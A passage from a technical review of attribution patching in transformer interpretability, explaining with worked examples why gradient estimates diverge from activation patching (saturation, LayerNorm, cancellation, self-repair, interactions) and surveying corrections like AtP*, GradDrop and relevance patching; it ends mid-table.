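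Kramár and colleagues give evidence that saturation causes false negatives in practice. For Pythia-12B on the Barcelona prompt, they recorded how much each query or key patch changed the attention weights. Many of the patches that attribution patching ranked far too low changed some weight by a large amount, as one would expect if the softmax was saturated before the patch. Recomputing the softmax exactly, and using the gradient only for what comes after it, removed many of these false negatives. Because this correction leaves the rest of the estimate unchanged, the improvement is good evidence that the softmax caused those errors.

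MLP neurons can saturate too. GELU is almost flat for inputs below about −3. If a patch raises a neuron's input from −4 to 2, its output rises by 1.95, but the linear estimate is about zero. Scoring the neuron's output instead of its input avoids this error. The error is harder to avoid when scoring edges into an MLP, because the gradient at the MLP's input has already passed back through GELU. Kramár and colleagues warn that these edges can have significant false negatives for this reason.

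### Opposite effects that nearly cancel

A patch effect includes direct and indirect effects, which can have opposite signs. Suppose that patching a neuron directly raises the logit difference by 2.0, but the resulting changes in later layers lower it by 1.8. The patch effect is 0.2, which is large for one neuron. The estimate of the direct effect is usually good because the final LayerNorm is the only nonlinearity on the direct path to the logits. The indirect effect is harder to estimate because it also passes through softmaxes and GELUs. If its estimate is 10% too large, the score is 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true effect.

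In general, a relative error in the indirect effect produces a relative error in the total effect that is larger by the ratio of the indirect effect to the total, which is nine here. If the direct and indirect effects are large and nearly cancel, errors of a few percent are therefore enough to make the backward estimate miss the patch's effect, even if the model isn't badly nonlinear.

To check for this in Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues divided the size of a neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. The ratios for three of the worst false negatives on the Barcelona prompt were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. A ratio of 5.35 means that the indirect effect is at least 4.35 times the total, so a 23% error in estimating the indirect effect could erase the score. With a ratio of 12.2, a 9% error could do so.

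The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect, so direct and indirect effects can't be cancelling. Two indirect effects could still cancel each other, because the gradient adds up the contributions of every path to the output. Kramár and colleagues found that blocking the gradient through one layer at a time improved the scores of all three neurons, which fits this explanation, but three neurons on one prompt are too few to show how common the problem is. Kramár and colleagues also report that cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt pair, so it should affect scores averaged over many pairs less.

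### LayerNorm and the direction of the stream

Because LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation, doubling every entry of the residual stream leaves its output the same. The output depends on the direction of the vector and not on its length. Let $x$ be the stream after subtracting the mean, and $\hat x$ the vector of length one in the same direction. Leaving out a constant factor and the learned parameters, LayerNorm computes $x/\lVert x\rVert$, and its matrix of derivatives is

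$$\frac{1}{\lVert x\rVert}\left(I - \hat x\hat x^{\top}\right)$$

The matrix in brackets removes the part of any change that is parallel to $x$. This is correct for a small change, because making the stream slightly longer or shorter has no effect. But it can be badly wrong for a large patch, because the parallel part of δ may be the patch's removal of old content from the stream.

Suppose the stream has two entries and a patch replaces (10, 0) with (6, 8), a change of (−4, 8). Both vectors have length 10. If the metric is ten times the first entry of the normalized vector, it falls from 10 to 6, so the true effect is −4. The gradient with respect to the first entry is zero because a small change there only changes the stream's length, which normalization removes. The gradient with respect to the second entry is also zero because turning a vector slightly away from an axis barely changes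 its component along that axis. The score is therefore 0. If the metric were ten times the second entry instead, the true effect and the score would both be 8, so the estimate detects the content the patch adds but misses the loss of the content it replaces.

This matters much less for heads than for the whole stream, because a single head usually changes only a small part of a long vector. Kramár and colleagues analysed the same simplified model, in which normalization is the only step. They found that the ordinary gradient is more accurate when the new vector is close to the old one, but that holding the divisor fixed is generally better when the angle between them is more than 60 degrees. In a real model, the gradient along the stream is exactly zero only just before the final LayerNorm, because at earlier points, changing the stream's length changes its size relative to the outputs that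 later layers add to it.

### Is LayerNorm to blame for the residual stream?

Nanda used LayerNorm to explain the poor scores for the residual stream and the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small. Because of the normalization, a patch's effect depends on its size relative to the rest of the stream. Replacing the output of an early layer is therefore a large change, because the stream contains little else at that point. Nanda also suggested a separate reason for the first MLP layer, which seems to act as an extension of the token embedding. With only about 50,000 tokens, the layer's outputs may be more like a set of separate points than a continuous range, so a linear approximation between two of them is unlikely to work.

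In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested the LayerNorm explanation by removing the division from GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a constant, one LayerNorm at a time, while fine-tuning the model so it could adjust. For GPT-2 small, the final loss on held-out web text was only 0.07 higher than for a control model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its LayerNorms.

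They then compared attribution patching with activation patching on 480 IOI prompts, replacing the residual stream before each layer. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over all positions and subtracted the total for the model without LayerNorm from the total for the control, so a positive difference would mean that removing LayerNorm reduced the error. The difference averaged −0.026 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so removing LayerNorm did not improve the estimate.

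Removing LayerNorm eliminated the error in direct logit attribution, which treats the final LayerNorm's divisor as a constant. The average error was 49% in the original model, 58% in the control, and zero in the model without LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues conclude that attribution patching's errors probably come from other nonlinearities.

Nanda observed which activations had large errors in one unaltered model, then suggested LayerNorm as a plausible reason. But large patches to the residual stream also change the inputs of every later softmax and GELU, so the same pattern would appear even if LayerNorm played no part. Baroni and colleagues ran a stronger test by changing LayerNorm itself and controlling for the fine-tuning. Their result shows that LayerNorm isn't needed for errors of this size.

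Fine-tuning without LayerNorm produces a different model, so the result doesn't show that LayerNorm contributes nothing in the original GPT-2. In GPT-2 medium, for example, the share of heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token fell from 55% to 45%. The other nonlinearities may have become harder to approximate even as LayerNorm's share of the error disappeared. A cleaner test would keep the original weights and hold every LayerNorm divisor at its unpatched value, both in the exact patch and in the gradient. Any remaining error would have to come from something else. Until someone reports such a test, it seems safest to treat LayerNorm as a possible contributor to residual stream errors rather than their main cause.

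### Products that count a change twice

An attention score is the product of a query and a key, and both depend on the residual stream. In an example from Edin and colleagues, the input is $X = 3$, the query is $4X = 12$ and the key is $5X = 15$, so the score is 180. Replacing $X$ with 0 makes the score 0, a true change of 180. The gradient with respect to $X$ is $4\times15 + 5\times12 = 120$, so the backward estimate is $120\times3 = 360$, twice the true change.

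The reason is clearer with the changes written out. If the query $q$ changes by $\delta_q$ and the key $k$ by $\delta_k$, the product changes by

$$\delta_q k + q\,\delta_k + \delta_q\delta_k$$

The gradient includes only the first two terms, which are −180 each here, and omits a term of +180. The estimate is worse when we start from $X = 0$ and patch in 3, because it misses the whole effect. The query and key are both zero at the start, so the estimate is 0 although the score rises by 180.

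The factor of two depends on replacing the input with zero. If the replacement is 2.7, the true change is −34.2 and the estimate is −36, which is 5% too large. With matched prompts, double counting may therefore be a minor problem for components that make small changes to the stream. Edin and colleagues point out that one component's output may affect the query much more than the key, or the reverse, in which case little is counted twice. A patch at a single position directly changes both the query and the key only for the score where that position attends to itself.

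The same error can arise when attention weights multiply values and in gated MLPs. In a gated MLP, both factors come from the same position, so a patch usually changes both.

### The general formula for the error

Zhang and Wang give one formula that covers all these cases. Let $H(a)$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the entries of the activation, called the Hessian. It measures how the gradient changes as the activation changes, after all the later layers have recomputed their outputs. Following the metric along the straight path from $a$ to $a+\delta$, Taylor's theorem gives

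$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla_a M(a)\cdot\delta + \int_0^1 (1-t)\;\delta^{\top}H(a+t\delta)\,\delta\;dt$$

The integral is the error of attribution patching, meaning the true effect minus the score. If the Hessian were the same along the whole path, it could come out of the integral, leaving $\int_0^1(1-t)\,dt = \tfrac12$. Separating that part gives

$$\text{error} = \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H(a)\,\delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)| \le \frac{L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3}{6}$$

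The remainder $\Phi$ comes from changes in the Hessian along the path, and $L_3$ limits how fast the Hessian can change with distance. The remainder is called cubic because its bound grows with the cube of the patch's length. This bound shrinks faster than the quadratic term as $\delta$ gets smaller, so for small enough patches the quadratic term is usually larger.

Applying the formula to the examples above gives very different splits:

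| Patch | True effect | Score | Quadratic term | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 6 to −2 | −8.78 | −0.20 | −0.79 | −7.80 |
| Sigmoid, −2 to 6 | 8.78 | 8.40 | 25.59 | −25.20 |
| LayerNorm, (10, 0) to (6, 8) | −4 | 0 | −3.2 | −0.8 |
| Query times key, 3 to 0 | −180 | −360 | 180 | 0 |
| Query times key, 0 to 3 | 180 | 0 | 180 | 0 |

The quadratic term accounts for all of the error in the product but only 9% of it in the saturated sigmoid, where both the slope and the second derivative are small at the starting point. In the reverse direction, the score looked so good because two large errors almost cancel.

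Zhang and Wang call the quadratic term dominant. This fits most of their measurements on head outputs, where including the term lowers the median error in GPT-2 small from 5.1% to 1.3%. It is less true of some important heads. On IOI, head 4.11 in GPT-2 small has the seventh-largest effect, 0.765, but its score of 0.174 ranks only 27th. The quadratic term adds 0.230, about 39% of the missing effect. On IOI in Pythia-410M, the remainder is large enough that including the quadratic term increases the errors for the top heads.

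The size of the patch and the nonlinearities after it both affect how large these terms are. Zhang and Wang's median relative errors differ widely between kinds of component:

| Component | Median error of the score | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head output | 4.1–7.4% | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B |
| Neuron, after its nonlinear function | 4.3–6.2% | Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B |
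| Neuron, before its nonlinear function | 32.8–35.4% | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B |
| Residual stream | 42.1–45.4% | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M |
| Output of a whole MLP layer | 45.6% | Qwen2.5-1.5B |

Depth can matter too. For the heads of GPT-2 small, the median estimate of $L_3$ falls from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, probably because a change in an early layer passes through more nonlinear functions on its way to the output. Gemma-2-2B shows no such trend.

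### Local curvature and the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang's main claim is that the error comes mostly from how the later network responds to a patch, not from the nonlinearity at the patched component. To test this, they compared two second derivatives with respect to $z$, the input to an MLP neuron's nonlinear function $f$. The local curvature, $f''(z)$, is the second derivative of $f$, and the network curvature, $d^2M/dz^2$, is the second derivative of the metric $M$. Across three model families, the network curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the correlation between them was 0.04. Using $f''(z)$ alone to correct the scores gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

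This shows that $f''(z)$ is useless as a correction by itself, but it is weaker evidence about where the curvature comes from. Write the metric as $G(f(z))$, where $G$ stands for everything after the neuron. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = G'\,f''(z) + G''\,f'(z)^2$$

The first term is the neuron's own curvature multiplied by $G'$, the sensitivity of the metric to the neuron's output. The second term contains the curvature of the later network. If the later network were linear, $G''$ would be zero and the network curvature would be $G' f''(z)$. Its correlation with $f''(z)$ could still be low, because $G'$ can vary greatly from neuron to neuron, and the ratio of the network curvature to $f''(z)$ would only reflect the size of $G'$. A fair test of the claim would compare the two terms.

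Most of the error for neuron inputs seems to come from the local term. Replacing a neuron's input with the value from the other prompt has the same true effect as replacing its output, because the input determines the output. Yet in Pythia-2.8B the median error is 35.4% when the estimate starts before the neuron's nonlinear function and 6.2% when it starts after it, with 27,393 measurements of each kind. The only difference is whether the linear estimate has to pass through that function. The source of the error is much more certain for head outputs and the residual stream. The model adds these vectors together without first applying a nonlinear function to them, so all of their error must arise later.

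The neuron test also provides almost no evidence about saturated attention. It includes no softmax. For attention, Zhang and Wang scored head outputs, which come after the softmax, rather than queries or keys. More importantly, the test measures curvature only at the starting point. In the sigmoid example, the second derivative is −0.025 at that point but reaches almost 1 in size elsewhere on the curve. A saturated attention weight can therefore have little curvature at the start, by either measure, and still produce an enormous error. For queries and keys, the patching results from Kramár and colleagues are more relevant, and they suggest that the error comes from the softmax immediately after the patch.

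The two explanations are also compatible. A patch to an early head's output can change a later head's queries or keys. In that case, the later head's softmax is part of the downstream network, and its saturation can make the early head's score too low.

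## Does a disagreement always mean the backward score is wrong?

Attribution patching estimates the patch effect, which forward patching measures directly. If both use the same component, replacement and metric, any gap between them is an error in the backward score. But researchers usually want to know how important a component is, and its patch effect can be a poor measure of that. If other components compensate for the patch, the effect is small even when the component contributes a lot to the output in a normal run.

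There are two views of what a disagreement means. On one view, the patch effect is the truth, because anyone can check it by rerunning the model, and every gap between it and the backward score is estimation error. On the other, the patch effect is exact but narrow, since it measures only what happens when one activation changes and everything after it responds. A component can matter a great deal and still have a patch effect near zero. This doesn't make the backward score better, because it estimates the same narrow quantity. Whether the backward score comes closer than the patch effect to the component's normal role depends on how the rest of the model compensates.

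### Self-repair

Compensation by later components is called self-repair, and the best-known case is IOI in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured a fall of 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. *MURANO* (2026), a paper on software for interpretability experiments, reports a slight rise, from 3.484 to 3.520, when the three heads were replaced with their mean outputs.

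Two groups of heads make up for the loss. Eight backup name movers contribute more to the right name, and the two negative name movers, which normally reduce the preference for it, reduce it less. The negative heads may account for most of the compensation. In *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026), replacing both negative heads with their mean outputs raised the preference for the right name by 2.27. Replacing the name movers as well left it only 0.14 above its original value. So without the negative heads, losing the name movers lowers the preference by about 2.13, compared with almost nothing in the intact model.

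*The Hydra Effect* describes similar behaviour when a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family recalls facts. When the researchers replaced one attention layer's output, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer, and late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair.

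In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested for self-repair after removing single heads on ordinary text. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. In Pythia-1B, many heads showed partial self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes removing a head improved the prediction.

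Some of this repair comes from the final LayerNorm. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. For a head with no later components to respond to it, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct contribution. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough indication.

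If the metric is the logit difference and its value is 3, the same 2% restores only 0.06. Using the logit difference therefore avoids much of this kind of self-repair, but not the kind that comes from other heads and neurons.

Rushing and Nanda say it is unclear what the "true effect" of a fully repaired head would be. They are less worried about repair when the goal is to find circuits, because a few components have much larger effects than the rest and partial repair rarely changes which ones those are. A result in *MURANO* supports this. Replacing one head at a time with its output from a corrupted prompt showed that the three name movers had the three largest negative effects of all heads, even though mean-ablating all three together had no effect.

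One reason may be that a corrupted output does more than remove information. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that every single patch can flip a model's decision when no single ablation does. In its example, the decision depends on the sign of a score, which starts at −1. Each component contributes −0.5, so deleting one leaves the score at −0.5 and doesn't change the decision. On the other prompt, each component contributes +1, so patching one in raises the score to +0.5 and flips the decision. The other components don't compensate in either case. A name mover's output from a prompt with the other answer can similarly push towards the wrong name, which is harder to make up for than a missing output.

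### Does the gradient include the compensation?

Self-repair makes the patch effect smaller than the direct contribution, but the patch effect differs from the backward score as a result only if the compensation is nonlinear.

In an example adapted from Rushing and Nanda, a head adds 2 to the logit difference, and a later component always subtracts 70% of whatever the head adds. Patching the head's contribution to 0 reduces their combined contribution from 0.6 to 0, so the patch effect is −0.6. Each unit from the head adds a net 0.3, and the patch removes 2 units, so the backward score is also −0.6.

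Now suppose the later component does nothing while the head adds at least 1.4, and makes up any shortfall below that. Patching the head lowers the total from 2 to 1.4, so the patch effect is again −0.6. But the later component doesn't respond to a small change at the starting point, so the backward score is −2.

| Later component | Direct contribution lost | Patch effect | Backward score |
|---|---|---|---|
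| Always cancels 70% | −2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Steps in below 1.4 | −2 | −0.6 | −2 |

In the second case, the backward score overstates the patch effect but correctly gives the head's contribution to the normal run. Nanda made a similar point about heads whose removal the model can compensate for. Later heads respond through nonlinear functions whose effects can cancel over the full patch but not partway through it. A linear estimate is therefore likely to flag the redundant head as important, which Nanda describes as in some ways "a feature not a bug". But Nanda adds that the estimate may have the wrong sign, so it is not a dependable way to find such heads. The score also depends on the direction of the patch. A denoising patch in the same case starts with the head at 0, where any small increase in the head's contribution reduces the backup's by the same amount, so the backward score is 0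 although the patch effect is +0.6.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the first of the two cases is more common in real models. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that produce more than half of the preference for the right verdict. They then changed these neurons' activations in steps, from their normal values to their values on a matched statement with the opposite verdict, and measured how much each of 81 later neurons and other directions contributed at every step.

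For 68 of the 81 components, the contribution changed along a nearly straight line with a clear slope, and 52 of these opposed the main neurons. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at three steps and used it to predict two more, with a median error of 9% of the contribution's range. A component whose contribution changed only below some threshold would have produced a bend. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test also followed a line, and all seven opposed the name-moving signal.

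If this holds generally, the gradient already includes most of the compensation, and self-repair shouldn't cause large disagreements between patching and attribution patching. The small errors that Zhang and Wang found for head outputs fit this account. But Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions from ones that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so they are not a random sample. Two extra steps also can't rule out other smooth curves.

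*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that layers often oppose each other even when no component is removed. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between their outputs. When the researchers changed how strongly one layer wrote, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. But GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern between adjacent layers, so it can't explain the backup heads in IOI.

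### Backups that neither score finds

The backup heads also need scores. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component. In that case, no score computed from those quantities can distinguish the two, even if they are measured exactly.

They tested this in GPT-2 small by measuring how well different scores separate the eight known backup heads from the other 133 candidates, again using the area under the ROC curve.

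| Score | State of the model | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ablation of one head | Intact | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | Intact | 0.650 |
| Corrected attribution patching (from Kramár and colleagues) | Intact | 0.665 |
| Gradient score | Name movers removed | 0.767 |
| Growth in the ablation effect when the name movers are removed | Both | 0.941 |
| The same comparison with corrected attribution patching | Both | 0.938 |

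In the intact model, attribution patching is slightly better than exact ablation at finding backups, which weakly supports Nanda's remark, but neither method does it well. When the score compares the intact model with one that lacks its name movers, the gradient estimate does almost as well as the exact measurement. The poor results therefore come from testing only the intact model, not from the linear approximation.

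The labels make this comparison somewhat easy for the last two methods, because Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by removing the name movers and looking for changes. A control makes the result more convincing by showing that it matters which heads are missing. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the area under the curve fell to about 0.40. The exact version takes two runs per head, but the researcher has to know the main heads first.

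This result is compatible with the straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues found. A head's contribution could rise steadily from 0 in the normal run to 2 when the name movers' signal is gone. The head would look dormant in the intact model even though its response has no threshold.

### Attention weights that replace each other

Edin and colleagues found another form of self-repair inside a single attention head. Suppose a head's attention weights on three positions are [0.5, 0.5, 0] and the values there are [1, 1, 0], so its output is 1. Removing the first position's attention score (its input to the softmax) moves all the attention to the second position, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Removing only the second score also leaves the output at 1. Removing both moves the attention to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

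The gradient also misses this. From the discussion of saturation, the slope of the metric with respect to the score $s_j$ is $p_j\sum_{k\neq j}p_k(g_j-g_k)$, where $p$ are the attention weights and $g$ are the derivatives of the metric with respect to them. The differences $g_j-g_k$ appear because raising $s_j$ raises $p_j$ at the rate $p_j(1-p_j)$ but lowers every other weight $p_k$ at the rate $p_jp_k$, and $1-p_j$ is the sum of the other weights. In the example, if the metric is the head's output, $g$ is [1, 1, 0]. For the first score, the term for the second position is zero because $g_1 = g_2$, and the term for the third is zero because $p_3 = 0$. The gradient is therefore zero, although the metric depends strongly on each of the first two weights.

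Real softmax weights are never exactly zero. With weights of [0.495, 0.495, 0.01] and the same values, the output is 0.99, and lowering the scores by 5 has these effects:

| Scores lowered by 5 | True effect | Backward estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First only | −0.010 | −0.025 |
| First and second | −0.590 | −0.050 |

A patch to the key at the first position changes only the first attention score, so both methods give the key a small effect. They agree closely, but neither shows how much the head relies on the two positions together. A patch to the query can lower both attention scores at once. Activation patching then measures the full −0.590, while the backward score misses most of it, an ordinary estimation error caused by the saturated softmax.

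Edin and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by looking at the most influential attention weights in several models. They selected cases where at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal derivatives $g$. In Llama-3.2 1B, on a fact-checking task, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. They found 65 to 1,200 such cases per input on average, depending on the model and dataset.

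These numbers depend on the chosen thresholds, and Edin and colleagues selected cases where the theory predicts self-repair. The test confirms that the effect exists in trained models, but it doesn't measure how many component scores are badly wrong as a result. Edin and colleagues also don't claim that a score should always estimate the joint effect. The joint effect is the right target if the change under study would affect several of the interacting attention scores, and the individual effect is the right target otherwise. It is hard to know which later attention scores a change to an early-layer component would reach.

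### What changing one component at a time leaves out

These cases all involve interactions. For two components A and B with joint patch effect $I(A,B)$, the interaction is

$$I(A,B) - I(A) - I(B)$$

No combination of single patches reveals this number. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much single patches can miss when the metric is a polynomial of degree up to three in the component changes. With two components, $x$ and $y$, the polynomial has ten possible terms. Three of them, $xy$, $x^2y$ and $xy^2$, vanish whenever only one component changes, so single patches can't detect 30% of the terms. With five components, the share is 40 of 56, or 71.4%. These figures count possible terms, not their size in a trained model. Still, two explanations of a circuit can both fit the results of all single patches and predict different results for a joint patch.

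The backward score keeps only the first-order terms, so it can't detect these interactions either. Perfect agreement between the two methods is no evidence that interactions are small.

Interactions can also make a single component's patch effect too large. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show that an ordinary patch effect combines the effect through the component with a term that depends on the state of other components. As a result, patching missed some components in the GPT-2 IOI circuit and overstated the importance of others. Overstatement is easy to overlook because self-repair gets most of the attention, but it means that a patch effect isn't a safe lower limit on importance.

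### Scores that measure something else

Some reported failures of "gradient attribution" concern scores that don't estimate a patch effect. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* compares the norm of a component's weight gradient with the accuracy lost when mean ablation removes the component. The models have four layers with four heads each and learn to reverse or sort lists of integers. On lists longer than those in training, the rank correlation between the two measures averaged 0.72 for reversal and 0.27 for sorting, and was −0.18 in one sorting model. The norm doesn't include the patch direction δ, so even a correlation of zero wouldn't be evidence against attribution patching.

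The study suggests that redundancy explains the mismatch. In the sorting models, removing a single component with a high gradient norm but little measured importance lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points. Removing these components together lowered it by 43.8 points, 14 times what the individual results predict, according to the study.

That ratio is too high because it compares the joint loss with the average individual loss. If the losses were additive, the joint loss would equal their sum. The ten sorting models had 35 heads of this kind, or 3.5 per model, so the predicted loss is about 11 points if the joint test removed all of them. The actual loss is then about four times the predicted loss. The ratio was similar in a separate test that removed only two components per model, where the loss was 25.4 points and the predicted loss was 6.

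A fourfold excess still suggests redundancy, but the metric may contribute to the excess. A list counts as correct only if every number is right. Removing one head can make the model less confident without changing its answer, and removing a second head as well can then cause an error.

In the two-component test on sorting, removing the components selected by gradient norm lowered performance by 25.4 points, compared with 13.9 for those selected by single ablation. On reversal, removing the components selected by gradient norm had the smaller effect, 10.1 points compared with 36.4. The sorting result varied widely between models, so it is only weak evidence that the gradient norm can identify components that matter together.

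*reward-lens* compares two different quantities in reward models, a component's direct contribution to the reward and its patch effect. The average rank correlation between them across 64 attention and MLP layers was −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in another, based on only three pairs of responses per model. In the first model, on a pair that tests helpfulness, the last three MLP layers had the largest direct contributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91. The largest patch effects were 30.31 and 11.53 for the first two MLP layers and 6.09 for the first attention layer.

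Early layers can have large total effects and small direct ones, because everything later depends on them. The study explains the small patch effects of late layers by redundancy, but this can't be the whole reason, because only the final normalization comes after the last MLP layer and no other component can respond to a patch there. The layer may simply contribute about the same amount to both responses, in which case swapping its output would change little.

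The patch effect of 30.31 is several times the average difference in reward between the two full responses in this category, which was only 6.4. The patched pair may have been unusual, or the patch may have put the model into a state that no real text produces. *reward-lens* includes a check for such states, based on *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). It measures how far a patched activation lies from the activations on ordinary data and flags distant ones. A large patch effect that fails this check is poor evidence of importance, even though the measurement is exact.

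Direct contributions can sometimes predict the results of an intervention. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) expresses the result of ablating a set of heads as the loss of their direct contributions plus a remainder, which covers normalization and the response of later components. If the remainder is at most ε, the direct contributions and the ablation result differ by at most ε. Only an intervention can show whether the remainder is small, so the bound alone doesn't guarantee that the two will be close.

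### Which test settles a disagreement?

Testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small takes 10,296 patches, which is feasible on short prompts. The 1,200 heads of GPT-2 XL make 719,400 pairs, and groups of three or more soon become too numerous to test exhaustively. A researcher therefore needs to suspect a specific problem before choosing a further test. The table includes three cases where the scores agree but both are misleading.

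| Possible cause | Backward or other cheap score | Single-component patch effect | Test that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Near zero | Large | Patch in fractions of δ and look for a change in slope |
| A backup that steps in past a threshold | Large | Small | Repeat the patch with later components held at their normal outputs |
| Compensation in proportion to the change | Small, though the direct contribution is large | Small | Patch only the direct path to the output, then each path through a later component |
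| A dormant backup | Near zero | Near zero | Remove the main components and score the rest again |
| Attention scores that replace each other | Near zero | Near zero | Remove both attention scores together |
| Redundant components with large weight gradients | High gradient norm | Small | Remove the group and compare the loss with the sum of single losses and with random groups of the same size |
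| Large direct contribution that is the same on both prompts | High direct contribution | Small | Compare the contributions on the two prompts |
| A patched state unlike any normal one | Moderate | Very large | Measure the distance from normal activations and repeat with a closer prompt pair |

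## Can the backward estimate be corrected, and at what cost?

Several corrections reduce the error of attribution patching, but the compute they need varies widely. Some change how the single backward pass treats a particular operation, so they still score every component at once. Others repeat the gradient computation for each component. Exact patching takes one forward pass per component, so it is the baseline for judging whether a correction that runs component by component is worth the compute.

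The saturated sigmoid from earlier is a convenient test case. Patching $a$ from 6 to −2 changes the metric $10\cdot\text{sigmoid}(a)$ by −8.78, but the plain backward score is only −0.20.

### Recomputing the softmax

When a researcher patches a query or a key, the softmax comes immediately after the patch. Kramár and colleagues therefore compute the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what follows them. This query-key fix is one of two changes in AtP\*, their improved version of attribution patching. If the patch changes the attention weights from $p$ to $p'$, and $g_k$ is the derivative of the metric with respect to the weight on position $k$, then

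$$\text{score} = \sum_k (p'_k - p_k)\,g_k$$

In the sigmoid example, the fix gives exactly the right value, −8.78, because the metric there is a constant times the attention weight. In a real model, the later layers aren't linear, so some error remains.

For queries, the software combines the queries from one run with the keys from the other, which takes about as much computation as the attention step of a normal forward pass. Keys look harder. A new key changes the attention weights at its own and every later position, so recomputing every softmax from scratch for each of $T$ keys takes on the order of $T^3$ steps. However, a new key at position $j$ changes only one attention score per query. The weight $p_j$ moves along a sigmoid, and all the other weights grow or shrink by a common factor. With $G = \sum_k p_k g_k$, each query's contribution simplifies to

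$$(p'_j - p_j)\left(g_j - \frac{G - p_j g_j}{1-p_j}\right)$$

This takes a fixed number of operations for each query and key, so the total grows only with $T^2$. Kramár and colleagues estimate that all queries and keys together take less compute than two forward passes.

The fix leaves the scores of head outputs, values and neurons unchanged, because none of them feeds directly into a softmax.

### Blocking one layer at a time

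The other change in AtP\* is GradDrop, which targets components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. GradDrop runs one backward pass for each of the model's $L$ layers. Each time, it sets the gradient through one layer's output to zero, as if that layer didn't respond to the patch. The score combines the sizes of the resulting estimates:

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|\text{score}_\ell\right|$$

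The divisor is $L-1$ because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero.

The earlier neuron has a direct effect of 2.0 and an indirect effect of −1.8, which the gradient overestimates as −1.98. Its plain score is therefore 0.02, while its true effect is 0.2. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the indirect effect passes through only one of them. Blocking that layer gives 2.0, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.02. The GradDrop score is (2.0 + 0.2)/11 = 0.20.

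The GradDrop score matches the true effect only by coincidence. With 36 layers the score would be 0.08, and if the plain score had been exactly right, GradDrop with 12 layers would have raised it to 0.36. GradDrop also discards the sign. It keeps such neurons in the ranking, but it doesn't estimate the size of their effects any better.

GradDrop adds $L$ backward passes, or $(L+1)/2$ if the software reuses intermediate results. On the Barcelona prompt, it improved the estimates for the three neurons described earlier, but most of the improvement for attention came from the query-key fix. Averaging over many prompt pairs already reduces cancellation, so Kramár and colleagues recommend GradDrop only for single pairs. For averages, they suggest the query-key fix for attention and the plain score for neurons.

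### New rules for the backward pass

Relevance patching (RelP) changes the gradient at several operations at once. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues took its rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that explains a network's output by distributing it backward over the layers, keeping the total the same at every layer. In that method, a component's share is its activation $a$ times a coefficient $\rho$, which is used in place of the gradient. RelP scores the component by multiplying $\rho$ by the patch direction $\delta$ instead, which gives $\delta\cdot\rho$.

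In practice, the software runs an ordinary backward pass but treats parts of some operations as constants:

| Operation | Rule | What the backward pass holds constant | Models that used the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm, or RMSNorm (a variant that doesn't subtract the mean) | LN-rule | The divisor | All eight |
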